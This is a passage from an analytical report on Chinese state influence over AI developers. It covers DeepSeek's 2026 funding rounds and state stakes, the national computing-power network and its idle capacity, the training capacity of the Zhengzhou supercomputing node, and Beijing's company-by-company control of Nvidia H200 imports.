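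The outside investors invested through a limited partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years, but they receive financial information and have priority to invest in later rounds. Liang's team insisted on checking who was backing every fund that took part. The sources named one exception to these terms, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up.

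Company records from July support part of this account. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) found that the fund was registered as a direct shareholder with about 0.28%, while a new partnership called Hangzhou Chengli held 8.52%. Tencent had contributed a third of the partnership's capital, and the other partners corresponded to the investors named in June. Direct shareholders normally have voting rights, so the claim that the fund has them is credible. The registry contains no information on lock-ups, so the two anonymous sources remain the only evidence for that exemption.

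The size of the stake can be worked out from a stock-exchange announcement by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker. It had invested in a fund that paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek:

- 2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 ≈ 351 billion yuan, the implied value of the company
- 1 billion ÷ 50 billion = 2%, the state fund's part of the money raised
- 1 billion ÷ 351 billion ≈ 0.28%, the state fund's part of the company

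The value of 351 billion yuan is an estimate because, as AsiaOne cautioned, the announcement did not specify whether the shares were new or carried different rights. Other reports put the value between about 320 billion and 400 billion yuan. But the last figure in the calculation agrees with the registry, so neither the price nor the size of the fund's investment is likely to be far wrong.

According to the registry, DeepSeek's registered capital rose, and the increase made up 8.8% of the new total. The partnership and the state fund hold all of the new capital, which is worth about 31 billion yuan at a company valuation of 351 billion. That is roughly what the outside investors reportedly paid, so Liang's 20 billion seems to have bought him no newly registered capital. The records do not show how he invested it. The state fund's contribution was about 3% of the outside investors' money alone.

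A shareholder with 0.28% can't block a decision, call a meeting or choose a director. It can attend shareholders' meetings, and the Company Law entitles it to read the company's financial reports and board resolutions. It may also ask to inspect the accounts. If DeepSeek's board resolved to stop publishing its weights or to move research abroad, the fund could read the resolution but not block it. A private agreement could give the fund more power, such as a veto over a sale of the company, but no such agreement has become public. Tencent is a limited partner in Hangzhou Chengli, so it has none of these statutory rights against DeepSeek itself and depends on what it negotiated with Liang.

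One billion yuan is also less than 2% of the fund's own money. Before the round closed, there was speculation that the Big Fund would lead it (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Officials may have wanted a larger share that Liang refused, or they may have wanted only a foothold. Nobody involved has publicly explained the size of the investment.

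### The October round

Liang went back to investors almost at once. Reuters reported that by mid-July DeepSeek was planning to raise up to 50 billion yuan more. In October a Shanghai newspaper, citing one source, put the target at about 100 billion yuan. DeepSeek did not comment when the state-run Global Times asked about it for *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The money was again mainly for computing power, and the company was reportedly building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia.

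At the end of the month, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* gave details of the round obtained by the site. According to the summary in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, with about 27% coming from state-owned investors, compared with 2% in June. The national AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan. China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities, and the insurer China Life each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. DeepSeek had doubled its target partway through because high-end Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive and it wanted cash in reserve in case an AI bubble burst.

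Registry records that became available in November make it possible to check the 27% figure. The new money went into a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which now holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists all 31 new partners and their shares of the partnership. Tencent holds 9.57% of it and reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, so the partnership must have raised about 104.5 billion yuan. The other partners' investments can be calculated from their shares of that total.

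| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Implied investment (billion yuan) | Implied share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 | 0.8% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 | 0.5% |
| CICC (two vehicles) | 1.91% | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 | 0.3% |
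| Total | 26.5% | 27.7 | 4.6% |

Including the AI fund's 1 billion, the total is 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round. The public records support The Information's figure.

The AI fund is not on the list of 31 partners, probably because it again bought its shares directly. The newly added capital makes up 17.43% of DeepSeek's registered capital, according to the amounts in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), but the partnership holds only 17.27%. The remaining 0.16% would have cost about 1 billion yuan at the price of the round. If the fund bought it, the fund now owns about 0.4% of DeepSeek and state-linked institutions together own about 5%, less than a tenth of which carries votes.

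*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reported that the 31 partners, like the June investors, have no votes. Liang owns 99% of the company that acts as general partner of both partnerships, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026). IT之家 put his combined direct and indirect stake at 67.42%, which would already exceed the two-thirds needed for the biggest decisions. If votes follow registered capital and Liang casts those of both partnerships, he controls about nine-tenths of the votes.

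He also did not bend the terms for state investors other than the fund. A person at an investment platform told 杨 that one state investor stayed out because its own rules did not let it invest through the partnership. Other sources said that investors who asked for concessions were told there was nothing to negotiate, and that DeepSeek rejected one sought-after backer after seeing its name on a list. These accounts are anonymous, and because investors were competing for places, fund managers who had secured one had reason to make it sound exclusive. But the accounts fit the records, which show that China Mobile, a central state-owned enterprise, invested on the same footing as a maker of phones or air conditioners.

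The 27% also combines investors with different motives. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare its stock-market listing, so the bank had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services that run DeepSeek's models. No public report describes an order from Beijing for any of them to invest, though a company whose chairman the Party appoints may not need an explicit order. The percentage also depends on whether indirect state holdings are counted. The largest private fund in the round, from the venture firm Monolith, took money from 13 listed companies, including Zijin Mining, whose biggest shareholder belongs to a county government in Fujian.

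### State stakes in the other developers

State investors also appear in several developers other than DeepSeek. State money would probably be scarce there if the state had settled on DeepSeek. Nobody publishes a full account of state holdings in the seven developers, and the evidence for the other six comes mostly from company announcements and press reports from 2021 to 2025, so it is older and less complete than DeepSeek's registry entries.

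Z.ai is the clearest case. In 2025 it announced investments from city-owned companies in four cities outside its home, Beijing. Hangzhou investors led a round of more than 1 billion yuan in March, the Zhuhai group Huafa added 500 million and a Chengdu investor 300 million, and two Shanghai groups committed 1 billion in July. Beijing's own AI fund had invested in 2024. The 2025 rounds total about 2.8 billion yuan, more than the National AI Industry Investment Fund has put into DeepSeek across both rounds. They also bought a far larger share of the company, because Z.ai was then worth less than a tenth of what DeepSeek is worth now. Hangzhou officials chose to fund a branch of Z.ai even though its competitor DeepSeek is based in their city.

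MiniMax and Moonshot raised most of their early money from private sources. Alibaba and Tencent invested in both, and in 2024 Alibaba disclosed that it held about 36% of Moonshot. According to press reports, a Shanghai city investor took part in MiniMax's last funding round before it went public. Both companies therefore depend more on the large internet groups than on the state, and Alibaba would be better placed than a ministry to absorb either of them.

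ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent do not need state capital. The state holds a special management share in ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary, and a state-linked fund reportedly took a similar 1% stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Press reports at the time described talks about such a stake at Tencent. These arrangements grew out of the regulation of news and video. They give officials a view inside the companies but do not fund AI research.

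Some investors also hold stakes in more than one developer. Tencent develops its own Hunyuan models, owns shares in MiniMax and Moonshot, and has invested 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek, ten times as much as the national AI fund has invested in the company. Cross-ownership could eventually reduce the number of frontier model lineages, and Tencent has bought more of the stakes that could bring this about than the central government has.

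### Champion or founder's company?

DeepSeek can look like an emerging national champion. State-linked institutions' share of its funding rose from 2% in one round to 27% in the next within about four months, and they supplied nearly 30 billion yuan in total. The national AI fund was the only investor with better terms than Tencent. SMIC's affiliate and the memory-chip maker CXMT joined the second round, so companies that Beijing counts on for domestic chips have now invested in the developer most likely to use those chips. Many investors told Yang that they took part partly to support Chinese large models. The state can also help by providing scarce chips or permission to buy them, which a shareholder register would not show.

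The other reading is that a founder in a strong position took money from state and private investors alike and gave up almost nothing in return. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) describes the June deal as a narrow opening that Liang kept under his control. According to one of Jiang's sources, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making models more intelligent, which does not suggest a company preparing to serve a ministry's plan. The state institutions apparently paid the same price as private investors, so nothing in the known terms amounts to a subsidy. With 0.4% of the vote, the national AI fund is best described as an observer with a right to see the company's documents.

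The second reading fits the evidence better for now. Z.ai also received state money, and more of it relative to its size, so the funding was hardly a special favour to DeepSeek. Private companies and Liang supplied about four-fifths of the money in the two rounds. The October increase still matters because it has given a group of powerful state-owned companies a financial interest in DeepSeek's success. China Mobile would no longer be neutral in a dispute over whose model the telecoms operators should promote or who should get the next large computing contract.

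The state can also ask for more than its formal control would suggest. Liang attended Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025, and officials can press him informally through window guidance without owning any shares. DeepSeek's planned listing will give them another chance to influence the company, because the stock exchange and the securities regulator both have to clear it. DeepSeek reportedly intends to submit its prospectus for the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, by the end of 2026 and to list in 2027. The prospectus should also disclose any special rights that the national AI fund holds, including any veto.

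## Pooling the nation's computing power

DeepSeek raised its money mainly to pay for computing power, and the state can supply that too. Since 2022 officials have been linking data centres across China into a network that could one day let any company rent processors about as easily as it buys electricity. If the state controlled a large pool of good processors, it could keep small developers competitive or give one favoured company a lead that the others could not match. So far officials have built an inventory of computing capacity and a marketplace for it, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are spending heavily on their own capacity.

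### From eight hubs to one network

The NDRC and three other agencies launched "East Data, West Computing" in February 2022. Most customers for computing are in the rich eastern cities, where land and electricity are expensive, while the west has cool air and cheap wind and solar power. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a commentary in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian security think tank, cites solar power at as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. Officials named eight regions as national computing hubs and encouraged companies to send the hubs work that can wait, such as training models or rendering films. Services that need an instant answer would stay near their users.

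Some hubs grew very quickly. Qingyang, in Gansu province, had no large server halls when officials chose it as a hub in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110 EFLOPS of capacity, according to *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (People's Daily, 2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) calculations a second.

By March 2026 the eight hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity. That share includes eastern capacity, because three of the hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. In June eastern China still had 55.9% of capacity and the west 32.6%, according to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), an opinion article by a Shanghai researcher.

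In April 2026 China's leaders made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecoms, urban pipelines and logistics (Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes the decision). Three agencies have been building separate parts of it, and it is easy to mix up their figures:

- MIIT oversees the national computing service platform, a marketplace with its own monitoring system. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has been building it since 2017.
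- The National Data Administration, which answers to the NDRC, has a test platform for monitoring and scheduling. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen hosts the monitoring system.
- The science ministry started the National Supercomputing Internet, which connects supercomputing centres and now has a "core node" in Zhengzhou.

### How a job reaches a machine

Providers list computing resources for hire on MIIT's platform, where a start-up that wants to fine-tune a model for a week, for example, can look for a suitable offer. By September 2026, more than 200 providers had listed over 2,000 products there, and customers could also call more than 300 models. The platform does not yet dispatch jobs across the whole country as one system; 澎湃新闻 (The Paper)'s *中国算力平台：全国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) described nationwide dispatch as the next step.

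People's Daily's *算力超市，让用户省钱又省心* (2026) describes how customers rent computing power through a city platform that Hangzhou opened in March 2025. The customer chooses a type of accelerator card and a rental period, agrees a plan and signs a contract. The platform then allocates the machines and provides a ready-to-use computing environment. Its manager said that large suppliers had told a film-effects company with an urgent project to wait two or three weeks, and that the platform found it machines within a day. The manager, who has an interest in promoting the service, also puts its prices at 10–15% below the market.

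Scheduling means deciding where a job runs. The network sends the customer's data and task to a data centre with free processors. Ideally, the choice of data centre also depends on how urgent the job is, what the customer can pay and which chips the software needs. A hospital scan has to be processed nearby, while a training job can wait for a distant machine.

In 2023, local governments began issuing compute vouchers, subsidies that companies can spend only on computing. In Hangzhou, the owner of a one-person export business got one after a neighbourhood-level review and used it to pay for AI services that charge by the token. The Strategist found that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer cities such as Kunming, a difference that works against the plan to move computing to where power is cheapest.

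The agencies running these platforms do not own most of the machines. According to 郭, the three state telecoms operators have 28% of the market, public clouds such as Alibaba's and Tencent's have 25%, and specialist computing companies have 22%. Most of the remaining quarter or so belongs to platforms owned by local governments. These are market shares, so ownership of the machines may be split differently. State-owned companies probably have at least half the market, but the central government does not control all of them. It appoints the heads of the telecoms operators, while city computing companies report to their city governments.

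Central control of this capacity is still far off. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, set out three stages in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first, a live database of the country's computing resources, is about 70% complete. In the second, over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate jobs within companies or between partners. The third, moving jobs freely among many providers, could take one or two decades. A China Mobile manager told People's Daily that it was still an open question whether the network needs a single scheduling authority and how its members would share the income.

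### What the official figures count

At the end of June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, up 177% in a year, according to MIIT, which implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025. Press reports of the ministry's announcement did not state the numerical precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. An EFLOPS figure means little without it, because a chip that supports both 8-bit and 16-bit operations can typically do twice as many 8-bit ones a second. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gave the March total of 1,880 EFLOPS in 16-bit operations, and the June figure appears to continue that series. CAICT's older national totals counted 32-bit operations, so the 268 EFLOPS that The Strategist gives for 2024 should not be compared with the June 2026 figure.

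The total is a theoretical peak that sums the rated speed of every chip, including idle ones and those in private companies' data centres. It therefore measures the country's hardware rather than the computing power the state can allocate. If an average card performs 4×10^14 16-bit operations a second, 2,185 EFLOPS equals about 5.5 million cards.

The National Data Administration was monitoring 1,370 EFLOPS in March, about 72% of the total. By late August it was monitoring 1,450, according to 东方财富网's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That is only 66% of the June total, so companies seem to be installing machines faster than officials can connect them. Monitored capacity is not necessarily available to rent.

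MIIT's platform has more than 10,000 registered enterprise users, but registered users are not necessarily customers. After a year and a half, Hangzhou's platform had over 400 registered users and had served just over 130 small and medium-sized companies. If the ratio of companies served to registered users is similar on the national platform, it has a few thousand actual customers.

The ministry plans to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That would require growth of about 40% a year from the June total, far slower than the past year's 177%.

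### Idle machines

Much of the computing capacity for hire goes unused. Data centres offered about 3.8 billion card-hours of AI computing in 2025 (a card-hour is one accelerator card for one hour), and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%, according to CAICT figures cited in *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026). The research institute of the server maker Inspur estimated average use at about 30%, and a Tencent Cloud manager put it below 30%.

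These estimates measure different things. *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026) explains the Tencent manager's calculation: chips achieve on average 60% of their rated efficiency and carry half of their possible load, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, whereas CAICT counted only hours. Tencent also sells cloud services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other operators run their machines badly.

郭 concludes from the CAICT figure that more than 60% of the nation's AI computing power is idle, but the figure probably covers only part of the nation's machines:

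- 3.8 billion card-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 434,000 cards
- 789 EFLOPS in mid-2025 ÷ 4×10^14 operations a second per card ≈ 2 million cards

If that assumed speed is right, CAICT counted about a fifth of the country's computing capacity. It most likely counted machines for rent and left out many that companies keep for their own use.

The better machines are in heavy use. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that almost no card in its cloud was idle. According to 郭, centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips run close to full, while most centres with lesser-known brands stand idle. Among centres with around a thousand cards, he estimates utilisation at 60–85% for the leading ones and 25–45% for most of those that are state-owned or in western China. 观察者网 (Guancha)'s *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) disputes a J.P. Morgan report's claim that up to 80% of Chinese data centres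 may be idle, because the figure combines AI centres with ordinary web hosting. The article describes a shortage of good computing power alongside a surplus of poor computing power, which fits the evidence better than a simple glut.

Local officials caused a good part of the surplus. They won credit for investment and installed capacity, and their subsidies attracted builders who had not secured customers. Xi Jinping complained about this, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The government has since restated that data centres should reach at least 60% use, and has barred new large ones in cities where existing centres run at less than half of capacity. A pool made from the spare capacity would therefore consist largely of machines that frontier developers don't want.

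### Why scattered cards do not make a training cluster

In pre-training, thousands of cards work on one model. Each card processes its own batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The cards combine their results before any of them starts the next step, so one slow card or connection delays them all.

Bandwidth is one obstacle. If a model has a trillion weights and the change to each weight takes two bytes, one full set of changes is two trillion bytes, which would take 160 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second line between two cities. If a training step takes 15 seconds inside a good cluster, the cards would spend most of their time waiting. Within a cluster, each card has its own fast connection and sends only part of the total.

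Latency, the delay before a message arrives, adds to the problem. Officials aim for no more than 20 milliseconds between the eight hubs, according to CGTN, and 郭 notes delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. Cards in the same hall exchange messages in millionths of a second. Developers often split individual layers of a model between cards, which may then exchange results hundreds of times in a single step. Five hundred exchanges at 20 milliseconds each would add ten seconds to the step.

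The chips also need different software. Nvidia's use CUDA and Huawei's use CANN, and Tom's Hardware considers it impossible to merge the two into one seamless cloud. A developer switching between them has to adapt and retest its training code. 郭 says efficiency falls sharply when operators link chips from different makers.

One way to reduce traffic between sites is DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their results. This could let a few distant clusters share a training run, but each site would still need many well-matched cards. A half-empty county data centre with a few hundred obscure cards would add little.

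### What the Zhengzhou node could train

The Zhengzhou node avoids most of these difficulties because its cards are in one place. It went online in July 2026 with more than 100,000 Chinese-made cards, the largest single pool of domestic AI computing on the supercomputing internet, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026). The computer maker Sugon built the system and spent three years developing a network fast enough for it. Henan Daily's *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (2026) wrongly calls it the world's only single cluster of 100,000 cards. The American developer xAI had one in Memphis in 2024.

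A simple formula gives the amount of training such a cluster could do:

total operations = cards × speed per card × utilisation × time

The example below relies on four assumptions:

- All 100,000 cards work on one job.
- Each card has a peak speed of 4×10^14 16-bit operations a second. This is plausible, because it would give the node 40 EFLOPS, and 大象新闻's *六网织未来* (2026) puts the whole of Henan province at 60.
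- The job achieves 35% of that peak. Developers have done a little better on mature Nvidia clusters, but a new Chinese system may do worse.
- The run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, without a long interruption.

The result is 100,000 × 4×10^14 × 0.35 × 7.8×10^6, or about 1.1×10^26 operations.

Developers rarely publish how much computing they used to train their current frontier models, so the comparison depends on older figures and estimates. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, the training run took about 3.3×10^24 operations. At the assumed speed, the Zhengzhou node could repeat that run in under three days.

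The largest American training runs are much bigger. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5×10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, including the stages after pre-training. The node would need nearly 14 months to do the same. If the largest runs grew fourfold over the following year, one in mid-2026 would require about 2×10^27 operations, which would take the node four and a half years. The state could therefore use Zhengzhou to train a model with some 30 times the computing used for V3, but probably not to match the biggest American runs.

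One customer is unlikely to get the whole node. Sugon's promotional text on 今日热点网, *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), lists more than 300 applications, over 70 of which have run at the scale of 10,000 cards. A developer with 10,000 cards for 90 days could perform about 1.1×10^25 operations, still three times as many as V3 needed.

It is not known whether any of the seven leading developers has pre-trained a frontier model on the node or elsewhere in the pool. The applications Sugon describes in detail are scientific, such as simulations of protein folding, turbulence and water molecules. Sugon also lists large models but does not name their developers. 快科技's *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线* (2026) reports that engineers have adapted more than 400 large models and world models to the system. These models can therefore run there, but they may have been trained elsewhere. Developers often do not disclose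 their hardware, so a frontier run could have taken place without an announcement.

### The developers' own clusters

DeepSeek, which used to rent computing power, now plans to build its own. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who say the company intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT cards at a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The choice of Huawei chips fits official policy on chip brands, which is a separate means of state influence.

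| System | Cards | Status | Operations in 90 days on the assumptions above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou core node | Over 100,000 | Online since July 2026 | 1.1×10^26 |
| DeepSeek's Ulanqab cluster | At least 160,000 | Planned, according to anonymous sources | 1.7×10^26 |
| Whole supercomputing internet | 250,000 | In use at many sites | Not one cluster |

The Ulanqab cards would cost more than 40 billion yuan, according to an estimate in 快科技's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026). That is about 250,000 yuan a card, and about a quarter of what DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds. The nearly 30 billion yuan from state-linked investors would cover about three-quarters of the cards' cost. State money may therefore support frontier training more through investment in DeepSeek than through the public marketplace.

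The site may also have room for many more cards. Bloomberg reported a planned capacity of one gigawatt, according to the Russian website ServerNews (2026). If each card needs two kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 160,000 cards would use about a third of that capacity.

Alibaba and ByteDance do not publish the sizes of their clusters, but their budgets give some idea. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The Financial Times reported at the end of that year that ByteDance planned to spend about 85 billion yuan on AI processors in 2026. At the price implied by DeepSeek's order, that sum would buy 340,000 cards, more than the supercomputing internet has. The comparison is rough, because ByteDance also buys more expensive Nvidia chips and uses many of its cards to answer users' questions. Some of its capacity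 is abroad, where American rules may limit its access.

Private investment has also gone to regions the state chose. Ulanqab has cheap electricity, weather cool enough to help cool data centers for ten months a year, and a two-hour train to Beijing. In August 2026, companies signed 12 computing projects there with planned investment of more than 130 billion yuan, according to 快科技. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported that the green-energy company Envision opened a campus there the same month, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts. Officials have drawn large AI clusters to a western region, but these clusters will serve the companies that build or lease them.

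### Help for small firms or a lever for the state

For now, small companies benefit most from pooling. Hangzhou's customers include online shops, research institutes and makers of AI-generated short dramas. One software company there calculated that eight high-end imported servers would cost 20 million yuan, a large sum to risk on an untested product. Renting with a voucher lets such a company test its idea before spending that much, usually with a model someone else built.

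A new frontier developer would need thousands of matched cards in one place for months, and engineers who could make them work. The Zhengzhou node could supply the cards, and Sugon has agreed with a Beijing research institute to develop a second system of the same size. If officials let newcomers book large shares of such systems at a low price, companies without a rich parent could still develop frontier models. Sugon says the node will be open to universities, companies and individuals (Wang and Ma, 2026, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*). That statement doesn't specify how much one customer may book, or who gets priority when the cards run short.

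Officials could use the same systems to favour one developer by putting its jobs first. MIIT has worked with the three telecoms operators on a state-run cloud to sell surplus computing power, according to government advisers cited in W.Media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power*. A CAICT engineer in the same article describes handing everything over to "our cloud" for scheduling. But on Gao's timetable, that level of control is many years away, and it would not extend to companies' own clusters unless officials forced the companies to join.

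The telecoms operators could give a developer preference much sooner, because they already own large clusters. China Mobile, one of DeepSeek's new investors, runs its own scheduling platform and could reserve a cluster for DeepSeek under an ordinary commercial contract. The reservation would not appear in the national network's published figures.

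## State control over which chips developers buy

Since mid-2025, Chinese officials have increasingly influenced which chips AI developers can get. They discourage or block purchases of Nvidia's processors, require Chinese chips in data centres built with state money, and approve imports of some Nvidia chips company by company. Company-by-company approval is the most direct way for the state to choose winners in AI. So far officials have approved four large buyers but have let in few chips for any of them.

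Most of what follows rests on anonymous sources. Officials have not published a ban, a quota or a list of approved buyers.

### Telling companies not to buy

The campaign began publicly on 31 July 2025, when the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

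The rest was window guidance, or informal instructions to companies. In August Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. The Financial Times reported that the pressure came from the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT. In September it reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip made for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders. Its sources said officials had concluded that the best Chinese chips now matched those Nvidia could legally sell in China.

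Nvidia's accounts are consistent with these reports. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025. In the quarter to October it sold only about $50 million, and the large orders it had hoped for never came, according to VectorShift's summary of its November earnings call. An American ban stopped sales in the spring, but Washington had resumed licensing by August. At the time, Nvidia blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition. A year later its spokesperson complained more directly of "China's own limits on US imports", according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026).

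A general instruction not to buy Nvidia chips applies to all developers, but it harms the big internet groups least because they already have large stocks of the chips or can rent them abroad.

### The rule for state-funded data centres

Local governments asked for Chinese chips before the central government did. In 2024, Shanghai set a target for more than half of the chips in its AI computing centres to be domestic by 2025.

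On 5 November 2025 Reuters, again citing anonymous sources, reported a much stricter national policy. Officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on those further along. Reuters could not establish whether the guidance covered the whole country or only some provinces. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so a strict reading would cover many private ones.

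Local governments also use electricity discounts to encourage the use of domestic chips. The Financial Times reported that month that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used them. The discount compensates for the extra electricity that Chinese chips generally need to do the same work. DeepSeek's planned Huawei cluster is in Inner Mongolia, so it may qualify.

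The rule mostly affects public computing power and guarantees sales for Huawei and smaller chipmakers such as Cambricon. It has less effect on developers that pay for their own machines. But The Information reported later in November 2025 that regulators had also barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. If so, officials had extended the policy to at least one private developer without state funding.

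### Approving the H200 company by company

The H200 is a far better chip than the H20 and was in Nvidia's top line until Blackwell replaced the Hopper generation of late 2022. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. By the end of the month, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026, according to Reuters' sources.

Beijing initially barred Nvidia's H200 chips but softened its position within weeks. In January, customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country (Edwards, 2026, *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips*). Bloomberg Tax's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026) then described approval in principle for three companies. Five days later, a Reuters report in The Standard, *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*, described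 firmer permission. DeepSeek joined the three on 30 January. The industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies, but the NDRC was still deciding the conditions, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*.

Later reports give more detail on the terms. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) covers the July reports, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) covers the August reports.

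| Reported in 2026 | Companies named | Quantity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | Open to discussion | Permission only to prepare orders |
| 28 January | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | Over 400,000 in total | Not yet settled |
| 30 January | DeepSeek | Not given | Not yet settled |
| 8 July | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek | Perhaps under 200,000 in total | Buyer states how many it needs and why; chips are for training |
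| 18 August | ByteDance, Tencent | About 10,000 each, delivered | Further chips to stay outside the mainland |

For months after January, no chips arrived, despite approval. One of Reuters' sources said the terms were so restrictive that buyers were not placing orders. In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had clearance from both governments and was restarting production, but a source at a Chinese company did not know whether Beijing had given final approval, according to a news report stored by LexisNexis. By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but no chips had been delivered. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, blamed Beijing, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. He had an interest in blaming Beijing, but Nvidia's finance chief also said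 in May that she did not know whether China would allow any imports.

Officials relented in July because developers were short of computing power for training. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) considered this a temporary measure that did not change the aim of self-sufficiency. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the total under discussion was less than half of what companies had asked for. Officials also wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference, the running of finished models.

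The first Nvidia H200 deliveries came in August. Sources told the Financial Times that Beijing wanted further chips kept outside the mainland and that regulators had suggested Hong Kong. Chips kept there would be of little use to developers because Hong Kong cannot supply the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

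By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). One person said several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October and said it had stopped shipping, but did not explain why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

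The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile. At the end of 2025 Reuters' sources put the H200's planned price in China at about $27,000:

- $2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips sold in the quarter
- 600,000 × $27,000 ≈ $16 billion, the value of the reported stockpile

Nvidia may have sold some of the stockpile in the previous quarter, or distributors may hold chips that nobody has yet bought. Otherwise, the two sources' estimates were too high. In either case, Beijing restricted chip purchases more tightly than the United States restricted sales for most of the year. The United States approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

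### A narrow list of large buyers

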